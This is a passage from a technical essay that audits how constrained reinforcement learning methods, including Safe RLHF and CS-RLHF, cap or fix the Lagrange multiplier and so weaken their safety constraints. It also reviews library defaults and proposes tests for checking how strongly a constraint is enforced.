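Suppose the toy problem also has an imitation term, 8(x − 2)², that pulls x towards 2. If the program divides only the other two terms by 1 + λ, x falls from 2.11 at λ = 0 towards 1.94 as λ goes to infinity, so it never reaches the constraint's limit of 1. If the program divided all three terms, or none of them, a large enough λ would bring x to 1.

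This probably did little damage in practice. The imitation data consist mostly of harmless answers, so the term seldom conflicts with the constraint. It would matter if a developer used the same formula with data that included compliance with dangerous requests, because raising λ then couldn't remove the behaviour the model learns from those examples.

The division also leaves the weight of the penalty on KL divergence from the reference model unchanged. The method subtracts this penalty from the reward and adds it to the cost, so its weight after the division is always β, or 0.1. This fixed weight limits how strongly the policy can avoid cost, but the limit is too loose to matter much. With λ very large and no imitation term, the best policy makes a response about 22,000 times less likely, relative to the reference model, for each extra unit of cost.

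### The paper's settings and a released script

The paper's table of settings lists the multiplier's starting value and learning rate but no maximum. A copy of the training script sets the maximum, `lambda_max`, to 5.0. The copy carries the copyright notice of PKU-Alignment, the Peking University group behind Safe RLHF, but is stored in another developer's repository for a smaller model.

It would be easy to conclude that the Beaver models had a capped multiplier, but the other settings don't match theirs:

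| Setting | Paper, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Starting λ | 1 / 0.5 / 1 | 1 |
| Multiplier learning rate α | 0.01 / 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Maximum λ | None listed | 5 |
| Cost limit | 0 / −3 / −3 | 0 |
| Imitation weight γ | 8 / 2 / 1 | 16 |
| KL weight β | 0.1 in each | 0.01 |
| PPO clipping range | 0.1 in each | 0.2 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 / 3 / 4 | 1 |

The script therefore shows that someone using this code could train with a cap of 5, but not that the published models were trained that way. The training curve doesn't settle this either, because λ stayed in single digits throughout, which is consistent with both a capped and an uncapped run. Settling it would require the configuration file or log from the original runs.

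With the script's own learning rate, a safeguard is nearly essential. Starting from 1 with a steady excess of 1, λ passes 5 at the ninth update. Without a cap, it would reach about 330 at the twelfth and about 10¹⁷ at the thirteenth. A cap of 5 prevents this, but it also turns the constraint into a penalty. If breaking the limit could raise the average reward by 4, the general bound on violations under a cap allows the average cost to exceed the limit by up to 0.8.

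The script's remaining stabilizers are mostly harmless. The script turns off normalization for both reward and cost, starts updating λ immediately, and averages cost over a window of 128. It also sets `clip_range_score` to 50. If that setting clips the cost model's scores at 50, it would rarely affect scores in the range the paper plots.

### The printed cost loss

For each token, the paper's cost loss takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, the reverse of PPO's ratio clip. With the paper's clipping range, the loss no longer corrects a costly token that has become more than 10 percent more likely.

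A misprint in an appendix is as plausible as a mistake in the program, so the training code needs to be checked. The same group's other library, SafePO, avoids the problem by combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping them.

The difference also disappears if the program takes only one gradient step on each batch, because every probability ratio is then exactly 1. The released script takes only one step because it generates 16 responses per device, trains on all of them at once and makes a single pass. A developer who used the printed formula and made several passes over each batch would weaken the correction from the second pass on.

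### What the results show

Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation set harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. Human raters also preferred Beaver-v3 for helpfulness, so the model didn't become safer merely by refusing everything. This is strong evidence that the full procedure works on prompts like those in the evaluation set.

The drop in harmful responses is much weaker evidence about the effect of the constraint. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues collected new preference data, retrained both scoring models and added prompts from researchers who had deliberately attacked the previous model. They also tightened the limit and reduced the imitation weight. Any of these changes could also have reduced harm under a fixed penalty. The model still doesn't meet the original requirement, which allowed no harmful responses, because 2.45 percent of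 its responses were harmful.

The team also chose which checkpoint to keep from each run, using the scoring models and human judgments on a small test set to find one that was well trained but hadn't begun to exploit errors in the scoring models. That is sensible, and they treated the competing methods the same way. But a harm rate measured on a chosen checkpoint doesn't show where training would have settled.

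A comparison with seven fixed weights comes closer to testing the multiplier. The team trained models on the reward minus ν times the cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but the adaptive multiplier beat them too.

This supports adapting the weight during training. It doesn't show that the constraint was hard, because a multiplier capped at 5 also adapts and might have outperformed the fixed weights just as clearly. The fixed weights also kept penalizing cost after the average had met the limit, which pushes a model towards needless caution. A fixed penalty on only the amount above the limit would have been a closer comparison, and a later method uses one.

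### CS-RLHF: a guarantee that needs a large weight

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, removed the multiplier update. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes:

J_R − λ · max(0, J_C)

Here λ is fixed, and J_C is again the average cost minus the limit. The cost model is a classifier whose score runs from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). They prove that the best solution earns at least as much reward as the constrained one and exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute reward.

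The proof assumes that a policy within the limit has a penalized score of at least zero, which can fail when rewards are negative. If rewards range from −R_max to R_max, violating the limit can increase the reward by up to 2R_max, so the condition should be λ ≥ 2R_max/ε. With rewards between −5 and 5, keeping the average violation below 0.01 requires a penalty weight of 1,000, not the 500 given by the printed condition.

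The experiments don't apply the condition, so the word "certifiable" doesn't apply to the weight they use. Pandit and colleagues write that they use "a fixed moderate λ" and no information about R_max, and that they chose the weight by trying several values. The largest weight in their published comparison is 30. With rewards between −5 and 5, the corrected bound at that weight allows a violation of 0.33, so an average limited to 0.5 could reach 0.83 on a scale that ends at 1.

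The comparison is between a fixed weight of 30 and a dynamic weight that stayed between 3 and 10. At 30, every plotted response fell in the safe region, though many lost much of their helpfulness. With the dynamic weight, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, remained unsafe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to dynamic multipliers being unstable. A simpler explanation is that the fixed weight was at least three times as large. If a multiplier stops at 10 while the average cost is still over the limit, either it has reached a cap or training ended before it could rise further.

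CS-RLHF gave safe responses to 106 of 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, while Safe RLHF did so for 22. CS-RLHF's own cost model scored the responses. The two methods differ in cost model and objective, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work. The result therefore can't show that a fixed penalty enforces a limit better than a multiplier does.

The Safe RLHF cost model may account for much of the difference. It classified only 94 of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. Pandit and colleagues found that it reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in refusals. It was about 85 percent accurate on data from its own project, but evidently less accurate on theirs.

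Their theoretical explanation for this is less convincing. They argue that rankings outnumber safety labels as the number of responses per prompt grows, so a safe response that keeps losing comparisons can end up with a positive cost. But the loss printed in *Safe RLHF* includes both responses' labels with every comparison, so the number of labels grows along with the number of rankings. In their example, a very safe response has a cost of −0.9, and with one label per comparison the slightly less safe response settles at −0.45, which still counts as safe.

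CS-RLHF can also choose among several candidate responses when a user sends a prompt. It scores each one by its reward minus λ times its excess cost and returns the one with the highest score. This applies the requirement to each response rather than to the average. With ten candidates, more than 90 percent of the answers were safe, compared with 60 percent for Safe RLHF. The fixed weight is an unnecessary weakness here, because the program has already computed every candidate's cost and could discard those over the limit, then choose the most helpful of the rest. If none remained, it could refuse.

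### LACONIC: a cap with a stated purpose

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, constrained the length of a model's answers rather than their harmfulness. They are unusually open about the cap on their multiplier. The aim is to solve mathematics problems while using at most B tokens per answer on average, where a token is a word or part of one. The multiplier can range from 0 to:

Λ = B/(L_max − B)

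L_max is the longest answer the program allows. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and an answer whose length L exceeds the budget B loses λ(L − B)/B. If λ is below Λ, a correct answer scores above zero however long it is. Without this cap on λ, a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one.

The cap is therefore meant to put correctness ahead of the budget. The accompanying proof that training ends within the budget holds only if meeting the budget never requires λ to exceed Λ. Suppose B is 2,000, L_max is 4,000 and every problem takes 3,000 tokens to solve correctly. Λ is then 1, a correct answer scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a model that maximizes the score will keep writing 3,000 tokens, 50% over the budget.

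The assumption seems to have held on the training problems. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, halving the cap from 0.3 to 0.15 barely changed the results, with answers on the test benchmarks averaging 2,106 tokens instead of 2,123. (One passage gives the lower cap as 0.1.) Average length during training also fell to the budget and stayed near it.

The test lengths are above 1,500 because the budget applied only to the training problems, where answers were limited to about 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000. A model trained with a budget of 2,000 averaged 2,462 tokens across four benchmarks and 3,976 on the hardest. Its accuracy was 50.3 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the original model, which used 5,176 tokens.

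This design is reasonable for answer length, since few users would want a wrong answer because the right one exceeded the length budget. Applied to harmlessness, the same rule would rank a useful but harmful answer above a harmless refusal, so a developer who copied the formula for that purpose would get the priorities wrong.

### Bounded multipliers and high-confidence limits

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, state what a bounded multiplier must satisfy. They train a policy against the worst choice from a bounded set of objectives, and show that constrained reinforcement learning is a special case in which the set contains multipliers. The bounded problem is equivalent to the constrained one if some policy meets every limit with some margin and the set contains at least one optimal multiplier. They suggest a "sufficiently large" set,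 leaving the developer to work out how large.

As with any cap, the set should extend somewhat beyond the optimal multiplier. The convergence theorem for the main algorithm also requires the objective to be strongly concave in the multiplier, curving downward by at least a fixed amount. The constrained problem doesn't meet this condition because its objective is linear in the multiplier. Subtracting a small multiple of λ² would add the curvature, but it acts like multiplier decay and leaves a violation proportional to λ.

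The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also searches for λ only between 0 and a chosen cap Λ. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses sample responses to find the λ at which the average cost should meet the limit. If the estimated cost is still too high at Λ, the search returns Λ and the constraint remains violated. Because the estimated cost never rises as λ increases, one evaluation at Λ before the search would reveal this.

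The same work calls its safety guarantee a "soft-constraint interpretation" inherited from Safe RLHF. "Soft" here means that the limit applies only to the average, and does not describe how firmly training enforces it.

Constrained RLHF, a 2023 method from Moskovitz and colleagues, also bounds its multipliers. An auditor has to convert those bounds into a maximum ratio of constraint weight to reward weight before comparing them with the required multiplier.

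*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 successor to Safe RLHF, as replacing the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee. A model can meet an average limit on the sampled responses by luck, and no choice of multiplier can prevent this. The guarantee addresses that weakness, but a developer can be 95 percent sure that the average cost is below 0 and still have a model that gives harmful answers to some prompts. A high-confidence limit on the share of harmful responses would be closer to the requirement Safe RLHF started with, although it would still depend on a cost model or human raters to identify the harm.

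## How often published methods weaken their constraints

Nobody seems to have counted how often published methods cap the multiplier, fix the penalty weight or finish training over the constraint limit. Spoor and colleagues come closest, but they ran their own experiments, 2,480 training runs on eight tasks, and did not check the settings in other people's papers. They write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had systematically described how the multiplier behaves in practice.

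Benchmarks rank methods by results, so they don't show how often methods weaken their constraints. *GUARD* (2023) finds Lagrangian methods generally safer than CPO and related methods. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reports the final reward and cost of each algorithm. On its eight multi-agent velocity tasks, a Lagrangian version of PPO ended with costs between 0 and 21 on seven tasks and 59.7 on the eighth. A reader can't tell from the 59.7 whether the multiplier had stopped at a cap, was still rising or had failed for some other reason.

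The share of published methods across the field that soften their constraints is unknown, but we can look up the defaults in the main software libraries and classify a small set of papers by hand.

### Four ways to report a cap

A paper may state its cap with or without justifying the value. The cap may appear only in the code, or there may be no cap.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a reason to bound the multiplier on a constraint. In one experiment, an agent was given an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground. The multiplier grew endlessly, the error of the network that predicts future reward diverged, and performance collapsed. Normalizing the multipliers prevented this. With the same normalization, the agent also met feasible constraints when the researchers imposed them one at a time. That result is more important here, because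 a bound that prevents a collapse might also weaken constraints that the agent could have met.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses a separate multiplier for each state. Some of these would go to infinity, so the paper sets a threshold above which it treats a multiplier as infinite. The threshold is the average size of the objective's gradient divided by the average size of the constraint's gradient. In the toy problem, which minimizes (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, the slopes at the solution have sizes 4 and 1, so the ratio is 4, which equals the required multiplier. The threshold is a sensible estimate of the multiplier needed, but it leaves no margin. If a program also used it as a cap, it would be too low in any state that needs a multiplier larger than the average.

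Some caps appear only in code. For example, GoodEureka reported a cap of 0.2 in SafePO's version of CUP, but the paper that introduced CUP sets no upper bound.

Confirming that a cap is absent also requires checking the code. A paper may not mention a cap that its code applies, so a classification based only on the text needs the provisional label "no cap mentioned".

### What the libraries do by default

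| Library and method | Upper limit on the cost weight | Default | What the documentation tells users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe, basic multiplier | Optional `lagrangian_upper_bound` | No cap | The setting and its default |
| OmniSafe, PID multiplier | `penalty_max`, or 1, depending on the normalization | The class has none and requires a value | "The maximum penalty" |
| OmniSafe, P3O and IPO | These are penalty methods by design | Set for each algorithm | Lists them as "Penalty Function Algorithms" |
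| SafePO, basic multiplier | None in the documented example | None shown | No mention in the example |
| FSRL, PID multiplier | No setting for one in the policy class | Not applicable | No mention |

OmniSafe's Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO use its basic multiplier. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Algorithms* adds three more Lagrangian methods, which reuse old experience. OmniSafe's configuration guide explains that each algorithm reads its settings from its own configuration file. That file can override the class default of no cap, so the default is good evidence of what OmniSafe's developers intended but weaker evidence about any particular run.

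OmniSafe's reference page describes both upper limits but includes no warning that a low value turns the constraint into a penalty. The Lagrangian tutorial doesn't mention an upper limit. The code it shows only stops λ from going below zero, whereas the class itself has a second argument for the maximum. If a paper names the library but not the version, readers can't tell which of these two forms of the code it used.

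The PID version sets λ with the feedback controller from Stooke and colleagues, and two switches determine the cap on λ. If `diff_norm` is on, λ can't exceed 1. If both `diff_norm` and `sum_norm` are off, λ can't exceed `penalty_max`. If only `sum_norm` is on, `penalty_max` has no effect and λ has no upper limit.

Whether capping λ at 1 weakens the constraint depends on the policy loss, which is in a different file. If the loss gives reward a weight of 1 − λ and cost a weight of λ, then λ = 1 removes the reward and the constraint can stay hard. If the loss is the usual reward minus λ times cost, cost gets at most the same weight as reward, and training on the toy problem would end at x = 2.5.

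FSRL's policy class builds its multiplier from only three controller coefficients, so users can't set a cap there, although the separate class that performs the update could still contain a fixed one. The cost limit defaults to infinity, so if a developer forgets to set it, every policy is feasible and the method trains without a constraint, even though the class is called `LagrangianPolicy`.

### Final costs in OmniSafe's benchmark

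OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports results for 16 algorithms that handle cost, each trained on 14 tasks for ten million steps with a cost limit of 25. The average final cost exceeded the limit in 80 of the 224 combinations of algorithm and task. All but five were in the eight navigation tasks.

| Family | Over the limit, navigation tasks | Over the limit, velocity tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic multiplier (PPOLag, TRPOLag, RCPO) | 17 of 24 | 2 of 18 |
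| PID multiplier (CPPOPID, TRPOPID) | 10 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| CUP, FOCOPS and P3O | 22 of 24 | 3 of 18 |
| CPO and PCPO | 15 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Sauté and Simmer, which track a safety budget | 11 of 32 | 0 of 24 |
| Early termination | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

A method can miss its limit without softening the constraint, so this is not a count of softened constraints. The first family uses no cap by default and still missed the limit in most navigation tasks. In one of them, where a car has to press buttons, RCPO ended with a reward of −2.0 and a cost of 43.5, compared with 17.5 and 374 for PPO without a constraint. RCPO gave up all of the reward and was still over the limit, so it can't have been accepting violations in return for reward. Learning to drive safely was probably too hard in the time available.

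Some of the misses are also too small or too noisy to mean much. TRPOLag had a cost of 25.1 on one task, just over the limit of 25, and PPOLag averaged 41 on another with a standard deviation of 61. The early-termination methods appear to always stay within the limit, but several of their costs are exactly 25.00 with no variation. We'd expect this from methods that end each episode when the cost reaches the limit, and it doesn't show that the agent learned to behave safely.

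### A cap that never binds

A cap on λ is not a fault if λ never needs to reach it, as in the experiments by Spoor and colleagues. They list a maximum penalty of 100 for the PID version but give no reason for it, so the cap falls in the "stated only" category.

Their results suggest that 100 is more than enough. They also trained agents with fixed weights of at most 10. On all eight tasks, one of those weights brought the average cost below the stricter of the two limits they tested, or within two units of it.

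Their settings make a λ of 100 hard to reach in any case. λ starts at 1, and each update adds 0.0001 times the current excess to the accumulated term. With one update per 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, so λ would reach 100 only if the excess averaged about 570 throughout. The maximum they listed for λ may also not have been active. Their policy-gradient formula divides by 1 + λ, and if they used OmniSafe's `sum_norm` option for this, the code did not apply that maximum.

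Even so, the PID version ended over the limit in 7 of 16 combinations of task and limit, compared with 4 of 16 for the ordinary update. The small coefficient is a likelier cause than the cap. On one navigation task with a limit of 10, the PID version ended at 27.5, and an excess of that size raises λ by only about 3 over the whole run. Reporting the final value of λ would let readers rule out saturation without this calculation.

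### A small set of recent papers

The eight papers in this set each appeared in 2025 or 2026, train a model under a stated constraint, and describe the multiplier or fixed weight that enforces it. They are a convenience sample of the papers that meet these criteria. Some stood out because their weights were unusual, so the proportions in this set can't be generalized to the field.

Four of the papers appear here for the first time. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) trains teams of agents and analyzes an update that keeps the multipliers above zero but sets no maximum. *EigenSafe* (2025) uses a single multiplier, although its theory requires one that varies with the state and action. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tests whether an image-recognition model can help a driving agent avoid collisions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint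 Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) learns the cost function from human comparisons.

In the table, a penalty on the violation with a fixed weight counts as a multiplier capped at that weight. *Safe RLHF* is older and appears last for comparison.

| Paper | How the text sets the weight on cost | Category |
|---|---|---|
| LACONIC | Learned, up to B/(L_max − B) | Stated and justified |
| Spoor and colleagues | Learned, with a maximum of 100 in the PID version | Stated only |
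| Milosevic and colleagues | Fixed at 30 | Stated only |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed, at 30 in the main comparison | Stated only |
| Tetteh and Fleming | Learned, "without an upper bound" | Absent, according to the text |
| *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* | Learned, with a lower bound of zero | No cap mentioned |
| *EigenSafe* | Learned, one value for all states | No cap mentioned |
| Li and colleagues | Learned, with no bounds printed | No cap mentioned |
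| *Safe RLHF* | Learned, with no maximum in the paper | No cap mentioned, though a related script sets 5 |

Methods in the same category can still differ. CS-RLHF and Milosevic and colleagues both give a theoretical condition for the weight but don't show that their chosen number satisfies it, so both belong in "stated only". LACONIC is in the top category even though its cap is meant to soften the length limit.

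*EigenSafe* reports that its multiplier, λ, grew large enough to enforce the constraint, which is the right thing to check. Plotting λ alongside the constraint violation would let readers check this themselves.

### An uncapped multiplier that missed its limit

Tetteh and Fleming provide the clearest case of an uncapped multiplier, and their agents still broke the limit. They trained with OmniSafe and a cost limit of 25. In the hardest driving setting, 31.6 percent of test episodes with the ordinary Lagrangian method had a collision cost above 100. Collision costs can't be negative, so the average across all episodes was above 31.6, which exceeds the limit.

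Adding the image model cut the share of such episodes to 19.4 percent. The image model had a negligible effect on the multiplier λ, so the improvement didn't come through it. Part of the improvement may have come from less active driving. With the image model, 28.6 percent of episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2 percent without it.

The length of training may explain the excess. A run of one million steps with 20,000 steps per epoch allows only 50 multiplier updates. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.035, the value in SafePO's example, λ could rise by only about 1.75. The tests also used the policy's most likely action instead of sampling one, which can change the cost. The agent's average reward in that setting was −653, so its collisions brought it little, if any, reward.

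### Why the text can't settle the matter

In the pseudocode published by Li and colleagues, each update adds the learning rate times the estimated excess to λ, with no upper or lower bound. If the program followed this exactly, λ would become negative after a long enough safe period, and training would then reward unsafe behaviour. The program almost certainly includes a step that prevents this but is missing from the pseudocode. It may also cap λ without the pseudocode showing it.

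Finding out whether Li and colleagues' implementation weakens its constraints would mean reading several codebases. They built their method on one team's code and their baselines on another's, and ran their language-model experiments with the *Safe RLHF* code. Their convergence theorem can't show this, because it applies to the update printed in the paper, which the code may not follow exactly.

A paper can also inherit a cap on the multiplier from its baselines. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which has "hard constraints" in its title, uses four SafePO algorithms as baselines, including CUP. Its published commands set the task, random seed and cost limit but leave the multiplier's settings at their defaults. If that version of SafePO capped CUP's multiplier at 0.2, the cap applied to the comparison by default, without anyone having to choose it.

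The cap would matter more than usual there, because the cost limit in those commands is zero. Cost can't fall below zero, so a multiplier that adds up the excess can never decrease. Unless violations stop altogether, it will reach any cap if training lasts long enough.

### L2C2, an open replacement of a hard constraint

Some papers openly turn a hard constraint into a soft penalty. In *L2C2*, Kobayashi (2022) wanted robot controllers that don't react violently to small changes in what they sense. The paper first states a "hard-constrained" problem. Within a small neighbourhood of each state, the outputs of the policy and of the network that predicts future reward may each change by at most K times the distance between two states. The constraint is on smoothness, which Kobayashi lists separately from safety, but the method likewise turns it into a soft penalty.

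Kobayashi gives two reasons why the problem can't be solved as stated. Nobody could choose a suitable K for every state in advance, and computing how sharply a neural network can change is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known and probably none exists. So the paper relaxes the constraint twice. It replaces the largest change in the neighbourhood with the average change over randomly sampled points, then adds that average to the training loss with a fixed weight.

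After the second step, K no longer appears in the objective, so halving it would not change the trained controller. Kobayashi states that "hard constraints are replaced by soft constraints", so a reader who reaches that sentence won't be misled, although the method's name still contains the word "constraint".

Kobayashi also presents the softness as an advantage. The smoothness term has more influence when the main loss is small, but the main loss is large and overrides it when the task calls for a sudden change of action. In four simulated tasks with added noise, controllers trained with the smoothness term performed as well as or better than those trained with conventional methods, and moved more smoothly than those trained without the term.

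This argument works for smoothness, since a robot sometimes has to move abruptly, but it would be a bad argument for a safety limit because the limit would be weakest wherever breaking it helped the task most.

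## Test the strength of a constraint

Code shows where a constraint could soften, but finding out whether it does in a particular task often takes an experiment. Experiments are also the only option when the code isn't public. Five tests are useful, and they need very different amounts of computing time. Reading an existing log takes almost none. In the study by Spoor and colleagues, one training run took about 23 processor core-hours. At that rate, retraining at three reward scales with ten random seeds each would take about 700 core-hours, and a sweep of 25 fixed weights with ten seeds each would take about 5,750.

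All but one of the tests require a limit that affects what the model learns, so an auditor should first train a model with no constraint. If that model already stays within the limit, λ will stay near zero and a weak method will pass as easily as a strong one. Stooke and colleagues ran this check in four environments, and unconstrained PPO broke every limit they used.

### Read the logs

The log should record λ, the raw cost and the limit at every multiplier update. The auditor then calculates the share of updates in the last tenth of training at which λ was at its maximum and the cost was above the limit. A share near zero is consistent with a true constraint, and a share near 100 percent means the multiplier saturated.

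The relation between λ and cost tells the auditor more. At the solution of a constrained problem, λ can be positive only if the cost is exactly at the limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* applies the same rule to individual states. A multiplier of zero marks a state safely inside the feasible region, a finite positive one marks a state on its boundary, and one that grows without end marks a state from which no policy can stay safe. For a whole training run, the combinations are:

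| λ late in training | Cost | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Below the limit | The limit doesn't bind, so the run tests nothing |
| Steady and positive | At the limit | Training is enforcing the constraint |
| At its known cap | Above the limit | Saturation |
| Steady, with no known cap | Above the limit | A hidden cap, decay, or a multiplier that has stopped updating |
| Still rising | Above the limit | Too little training, or an unattainable limit |
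| Steady and positive | Well below the limit | A fixed weight, or a multiplier that can't fall |

A single reading of λ and cost can be misleading because the two often oscillate out of step. Stooke and colleagues show a run in which λ lags cost by a quarter of a cycle, so λ is still high after cost has dropped below the limit. Averaging both over at least one full cycle avoids this misreading.

The log also has to record the weight that training uses. In OmniSafe's PID multiplier, that weight is `cost_penalty`, while `pid_i` holds the accumulated excess. With both normalization switches off, the code caps `cost_penalty` at `penalty_max` but not `pid_i`, so a plot of `pid_i` would make the multiplier appear to be still rising after the weight had reached its cap. The weight can also stay at the cap after the cost falls below the limit, because the accumulated excess takes time to shrink.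 Suppose the cap is 100, `pid_i` has reached 150, and the cost then falls to 10 below the limit. With a coefficient of 0.001, the weight stays at the cap for another 5,000 updates. The count should therefore include only updates at which the cost exceeds the limit.

### Set a limit that no policy can meet

Setting a limit of −1 on a cost that can never be negative tests whether the multiplier is capped. The cost exceeds the limit by at least 1 at every update, so an uncapped multiplier has to keep rising. Paternain and colleagues note that an infeasible problem has an infinite multiplier. If the multiplier levels off instead, it is capped at that value.

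Suppose x in the toy problem can't go below 0 and the limit is −1. With a step size of 1, an uncapped multiplier is 4, 6, 7 and 8 after the first four updates and reaches 104 after 100. With a cap of Λ = 5, it reaches 5 at the second update and stays there.

An auditor with access to the code can start with a test that needs no training. SafePO's documentation shows a single call that takes an episode's cost and updates λ. Calling it 3,000 times with a cost of 50 and a limit of 25 should raise λ to about 105, because Adam adds about 0.035 each time. If λ stops rising before then, the multiplier's own code contains a cap.

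This quick version misses problems outside the multiplier's code, such as a training loop that resets λ or a clip on the cost gradient. A real training run with the impossible limit can expose those too. As an unrestricted multiplier grows, the policy should give up reward until it behaves like one trained only to minimize cost. If λ keeps rising but the policy still earns high reward at high cost, something between the multiplier and the policy is probably limiting the multiplier's effect.

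Some plateaus are harmless. Stooke and colleagues plot λ/(1 + λ), which levels off at 1 however large λ becomes. Decay of the multiplier also produces a plateau, but its height changes with the limit. If each update keeps 90 percent of λ and adds the excess, λ in the toy problem levels off at 10 for a limit of −1 and at 20 for a limit of −2, whereas a cap would hold it at the same value for both limits.

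### Multiply the reward

Finding a cap doesn't show whether it is too low for the task. To find out, the auditor multiplies the reward by 2, 5 and 10, leaves the cost and its limit alone, and retrains. Under a true constraint, the final cost stays at the limit, because rescaling the reward changes the required multiplier but not the best feasible policy. The toy problem, which minimizes (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, shows the contrast with a cap of 5:

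| Reward multiplied by | Required multiplier | Final x, free multiplier | Final x, Λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 1 | 2.75 |

The capped method stays within the limit at the original reward scale but breaks it when the reward doubles. A method that stays within the limit at ten times the reward may still have a cap, but in a convex problem that cap is at least ten times what the original task needs.

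The main cause of false alarms is a multiplier that hasn't had time to rise. An auditor should prevent this by scaling the multiplier's starting value and step size with the reward. In experiments by Stooke and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.01 at the original reward scale produced the same learning curves as 0.1 with ten times the reward and 0.001 with a tenth of it. The auditor should not scale the multiplier's cap, because raising it by the same factor would hide the constraint's weakness.

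The test can also miss a cap that is too low, because normalizing the reward or balancing the two gradients cancels the extra factor. To avoid this, the auditor can apply the factor after that step, for example by multiplying the normalized reward advantages by 10 just before the program subtracts the cost term.

Other terms in the loss, such as a bonus for random actions, become relatively weaker as the reward grows. This can change how the model behaves at the limit, but it shouldn't make a properly constrained model exceed it.

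### Change the limit

Retraining at several limits shows whether the achieved cost follows the stated one. In the toy problem:

| Limit | Free multiplier | Cap of 5 | Fixed weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With a fixed weight, x doesn't change when the limit does. With a capped multiplier, x falls with the limit only down to 0.5, where the required multiplier reaches the cap of 5. At a limit of 4, the constraint doesn't bind, so x stays at 3 even with an uncapped multiplier.

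The test takes less compute if the auditor changes the limit partway through one run. Stooke and colleagues raised it from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps in one task, and from 50 to 100 in another, to study how cost approaches a new limit. To test the constraint's strength, the auditor should lower the limit instead, because raising it only requires λ to fall.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, provide a revealing example. Their method learns from a fixed data set instead of by trial and error. It draws the weight on cost from a short list of values between 0 and a cap, and learns during training which values to favour. They report costs as multiples of the limit, and converting these back gives the actual costs for a simulated drone that flies in circles:

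| Weight on cost | Limit 5 | Limit 20 | Limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| From an evenly spaced list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From a list with more small values | 1.2 | 7.2 | 34 |

With the evenly spaced list, the drone was safe, but its behaviour hardly changed with the limit. At a limit of 40, it earned a normalized reward of 0.45, compared with 0.65 with the other list. The other list had more small weights so that the method could penalize cost less when the limit was loose. Part of the apparent tracking of the limit therefore came from the developers' choice of weights.

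The achieved cost can also stop falling because no policy can lower it further. Training a model only to minimize cost shows the lowest achievable value. If the cost levels off well above that value during the sweep, a weak penalty or a training failure is the more likely cause.

*CSPO* reports stable behaviour across a wide range of limits. Sweeps like this are more informative than results at one limit, as long as they include limits tight enough to need a large multiplier.

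### Sweep fixed weights

The test that takes the most compute estimates the required multiplier directly. The auditor switches off the multiplier update, trains at many fixed weights and finds the weight at which the constraint cost crosses the limit. That weight is an estimate of λ*, and the multiplier's cap should be well above it.

Chemingui and colleagues varied the cap on the multiplier. With a cap of 2 and a cost limit of 5, their method broke the limit on five of eight tasks, and the circling drone ended at a cost of about 67. With a cap of 5 or 10, it met the limit on all eight. These results contradict their claim in the theory section that any positive cap gives an equivalent problem because the multiplier's term is zero at the solution. The term is zero there, but a different choice can still be better under a smaller multiplier. In the toy problem, λ(x − 1) is zero at x = 1 for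 every λ, yet with λ = 1 the best x is 2.5.

The drone results also show why comparing λ* with the cap may not be enough. At the limit of 5, the five fixed weights gave costs of 91, 83, 12, 0 and 0. If these weights were the ones in the paper's example list (0, 0.5, 1.12, 2.5 and 5), λ* was between 1.12 and 2.5, and even the fixed weight of 1.12 gave a much lower cost than the method with a cap of 2. This is probably because the method also keeps drawing smaller weights, so its average weight stays below the cap. For such a method, the auditor should compare λ* with the highest average weight the method can sustain.

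A failed sweep doesn't show that an adaptive multiplier would fail too, because there may be no fixed weight that meets the limit exactly. The constrained quantity may jump from well above the limit to well below it between two neighbouring weights. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues asked an agent to divide its time between two regions, even the correct multipliers didn't favour a feasible policy.

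### The study by Spoor and colleagues

Spoor and colleagues ran the largest published sweep of this kind, in a study revised in March 2026. They used eight simulated tasks. In four, a simple robot has to circle, reach a goal, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. In the other four, a robot has to run as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit.

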